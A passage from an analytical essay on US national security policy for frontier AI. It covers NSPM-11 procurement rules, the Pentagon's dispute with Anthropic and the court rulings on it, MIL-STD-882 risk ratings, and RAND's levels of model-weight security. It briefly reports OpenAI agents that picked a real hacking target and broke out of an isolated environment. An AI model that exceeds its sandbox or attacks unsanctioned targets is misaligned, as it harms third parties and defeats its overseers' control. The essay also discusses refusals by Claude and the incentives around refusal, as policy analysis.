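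Clayton is not well placed to act as an outside check on the benchmark, because he oversees the NSA. He could, however, settle interagency disputes, which had slowed the government's response since the spring. In August, an expert close to the administration's discussions told CNN that AI policy was "somewhat of a mess". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained the same month about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

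So far the group has used existing government powers. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported in October that it was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate investigations and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum mentions misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and companies that break the law. One of its aims is also to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

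The meeting on 3 December produced the accord's first dates, more than two months after the signing. Officials there also repeated their view that recent discoveries by AI companies were not an immediate and widespread threat to encryption. The NSA had said the day before that the unspecified discoveries posed a "significant threat", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Both statements could be true, but the public cannot judge either.

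Current law is better suited to people who misuse AI than to AI agents that cause harm on their own. Section 4 of the executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the main federal hacking law generally requires intent to gain unauthorized access. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank plainly has that intent, but it is much less clear who intended the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking exercise inside a closed environment, and the agents chose the real target themselves. Hugging Face might sue for negligence, but a prosecutor would have a hard time showing intent, and neither the order nor the accord creates a duty that would remove the need to show it.

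## Military purchasing rules and the protection of model weights

Security institutions also influence safety standards as customers, because they can write requirements into contracts without waiting for a new law. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). AI companies also need these institutions' expertise in keeping secrets to stop foreign spies from copying their model weights.

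### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order on frontier models, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires their AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

- **Reliable:** it does what the task requires, without failing, in given conditions.
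- **Robust:** it keeps working well when conditions change, even beyond those its designers intended.
- **Steerable:** people can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor what it does and correct it.

The last two matter most for agents that exceed their instructions, a problem the NSA's benchmark does not measure. The memorandum sets no failure rate for any of the four. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods to White House officials, who would review them before any publication.

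Agencies must also ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether approval would permit all of these acts or only the last. The White House's summary applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets such conduct to include limiting the government's use of a model, though the memorandum does not state this. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

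### The reviews it removed

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". The guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contained most of the detailed rules. It banned some uses outright, such as removing human beings from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. It also listed "high-impact" uses, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and running malicious software that could spread by itself. Before using AI for one of these, an agency had to:

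- write a risk assessment, and give up the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks
- test the system in a realistic setting, and not use it if it failed
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, where practicable
- train its operators and give them a way to report unsafe behaviour
- keep monitoring the system and have people review it periodically

DataGuidance notes that agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year. These rules came close to a full safety standard because they included a check and a consequence, but agencies could waive some of them and mostly judged their own compliance. The rules did not cover autonomous weapons, which have a separate Pentagon directive. NSPM-11 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days.

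Some of the lost reviews could return under a new policy on AI in national security systems, which NSPM-11 also called for by 3 September. The policy is meant to be consistent with the rules for civilian agencies to the extent appropriate. Those rules, in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, still require minimum precautions for high-impact AI. But the old framework lapsed in June, before its replacement was due.

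In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC mainly complains that the new memorandum promises to respect constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens too.

Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave separate, more favourable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's main protections into law and pay for independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people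 will trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked the civilian AI Safety Institute to test models before public release, including for autonomous malicious behaviour, but left security agencies to evaluate AI for their own use. Nguyen's further claim that the Biden system sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing, while the new one brings testing in-house, therefore overstates the change. For purchasing, the larger loss was the conditions that could stop an agency from using a system.

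### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clause against disabling systems followed a long argument with Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which were mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

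In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

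The Pentagon held that a vendor should not be able to veto lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

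Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two rulings

The district court in California considered the law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". It provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the other case. On 27 August it ruled for the company on most of its claims. The court found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them. The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it defended. It dropped its main argument,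 that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation must also be malicious. The majority disagreed and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

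Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence of danger. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused questions in 2025. The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

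On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company, arguing that companies could not promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

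For now both rulings apply. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Does a buyer's control make AI safer?

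The Pentagon has a good safety reason to want control over changes to a model. Test results apply only to the version tested, so a vendor that updates the model without notice may make them worthless. Rickover controlled the design of his reactors for similar reasons. Switching off a system can also be dangerous, as the shutdown of the *Thresher*'s reactor showed.

A developer may discover a serious fault after the military has installed its model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from ordinary customers within hours of receiving the government's letter. Under NSPM-11, it would need official approval to withdraw a system the military had deployed. The memorandum sets no deadline for that approval and does not require vendors to report dangerous faults. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, though its classified annex may cover the subject.

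The demand for "all lawful uses" is harder to defend as a safety measure. Claude's usage terms were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic also could not see how the military was using the model, so the terms could not have made Claude fail in battle. Removing them would have given commanders more freedom without making the model more reliable. The Pentagon can fairly answer that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the country fights, but that argument is about authority and does not address Amodei's claim that the model was not ready.

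Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, but the appeals court accepted past refusals as evidence of a security risk. This gives companies that want military contracts a reason to train their models to refuse less. Fewer refusals may suit a trained analyst with a lawful task, but they also remove a barrier to harm if someone steals the analyst's account or an AI agent misinterprets its orders.

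### Severity, probability and who accepts the risk

The Pentagon already has a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Under the 2012 edition, 882E, engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. A "catastrophic" accident kills or permanently disables someone, does significant, irreversible environmental damage, or costs at least $10 million. The standard's example probability scale rates how likely an accident is over the lifetime of one item, such as one vehicle.

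| Chance over an item's lifetime | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

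The rating determines who can accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, the executive in charge of a group of programmes can accept a serious one, and the armed service's top purchasing official can accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree.

Suppose that the army buys driverless supply trucks that use AI to detect people. The hazard is that a truck fails to see someone and kills them, which is catastrophic. Engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 5,000 over a truck's lifetime. That is remote, so the risk is serious. They then add a separate radar that brakes the truck and fails in only 1 of every 500 emergencies. If the two systems fail independently, the chance falls to

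1/5,000 × 1/500 = 1/2,500,000,

which is improbable. The risk is now medium, and the programme manager can accept it. If trials in dust then show that both systems often miss the same people, and the real chance is 1 in 400, the risk becomes high and only the top purchasing official can accept it.

The standard permits dangerous systems but makes a named official responsible for accepting each risk. It also puts one death and a million deaths in the same category, "catastrophic", which is a gap that matters for advanced AI.

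882E states that engineers usually cannot estimate the chance of software failure from past data. It therefore classifies software by how much control it has, and requires more rigorous work when the software can cause a severe accident without human intervention. In the most serious cases, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they don't, the programme must record the risk as high. This approach is poorly suited to a large AI model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights and reading the code reveals little about it.

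### Have arms-race arguments weakened the thresholds?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the military is abandoning this kind of discipline. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have used talk of an arms race and human extinction to replace established safety engineering with vaguer terms and tests. They say this "safety revisionism" speeds up military adoption by lowering the level of safety a system must reach, and that AI models should meet the same thresholds as other defence systems.

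Some later events support Khlaaf and Myers West. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Pentagon office that independently oversees the testing of major weapons. His AI strategy of January 2026 said the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This is nearly the argument that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, and it is now official policy. NSPM-11 likewise says that "undue bureaucracy" slowed adoption while competitors moved ahead, and it removed the 2024 reviews.

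But NSM-25 also warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors, and it came with those reviews. Competition with China was an argument for both policies, so it cannot by itself explain why NSM-25 kept the safeguards and NSPM-11 dropped them. The change of president explains the difference at least as well. NSPM-11 also requires testing, and neither memorandum repealed MIL-STD-882.

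The dispute with Anthropic only partly fits Khlaaf and Myers West's account of the companies. Anthropic asked for more caution about lethal autonomy than the Pentagon did, but it had also agreed to drop most of its other limits. The best evidence for their account is that two well-resourced organizations argued for months about whether Claude was reliable enough to help kill people, and neither publicly stated what failure rate would be acceptable.

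### Five levels of security for model weights

Protecting model weights better suits the security agencies' skills. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing staff. It also defined five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
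| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the network. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 × 10¹² bytes. A thief who could send out 100 megabytes a second unnoticed would need

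2 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. If the company's controls would detect anything above 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take a thousand times as long, or about 231 days.

Level 5 requires much more. A company would have to keep the weights on an almost completely isolated network, inspect its equipment for tampering and check the origin of its chips. In 2024, RAND thought this was not yet possible and that companies would need help from the national security community. Companies don't know all the secret methods foreign spies use, so they cannot run realistic tests of their defences. They also lack a government's power to investigate job applicants, and no company can easily afford to defend itself against a billion-dollar operation.

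### Help from the NSA

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI. In April 2024 it published advice on running AI systems securely with other American agencies and those of four allies. NSM-25 also tasked it with building classified tests of how models could help attackers, a step towards the 2026 benchmark.

NSPM-11 went further on protection by giving the NSA and other agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with companies through the AI Security Center. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, carry out practice attacks, help to vet staff, protect data centres and do research that companies "cannot undertake alone". This support closely matches what level 5 requires, but companies don't have to take part or reach a particular level.

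Outsiders have little evidence of how well the companies protect their weights, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. According to Belfield, none reached level 3 in 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data, but said these did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither company claimed to be secure against a determined state. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated environment. This suggests that isolation is harder than developers had assumed, though it does not mean anyone could have copied the weights.

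The Pentagon's purchasing policy could also hinder efforts to protect model weights. Under NSPM-11, an agency that has to end its contracts with a company may need a temporary exception to keep sharing threat intelligence under those contracts. China has the same interest in stealing a model whether or not its developer accepts "all lawful uses". A company that has been through a dispute like Anthropic's may also hesitate to let the Pentagon's intelligence agency vet its employees.

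| | Purchasing under NSPM-11 | MIL-STD-882 | Protection of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the threshold? | The security agencies | The Pentagon, in a published standard | Each company, though RAND offers levels |
| What do the testers test? | Reliability and control in government use | The severity and likelihood of accidents | Resistance to theft |
| Who checks the tester? | Mostly commanders and agency heads | A users' representative, for the larger risks | Nobody, unless the company invites the NSA or others |
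| What follows from failure? | The agency can reject the system or end the contract | A more senior official must accept the risk | Nothing in law |
| Who can see the result? | Mainly officials | Mainly the programme and its contractor | The company and its partners |

Protecting model weights is probably where security agencies can add most to what a civilian regulator could do. They have knowledge and powers that no civilian testing institute has, and their motives here match the public's unusually well, since the NSA gains nothing if China steals an American model. Protecting weights also supports other safety measures, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

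A well-guarded model can still be unsafe, and very strict protection may make its faults harder to discover because fewer people can examine it. A company that moves towards level 5 would need to give independent safety testers secure access, which NSPM-11's list of possible help does not include.
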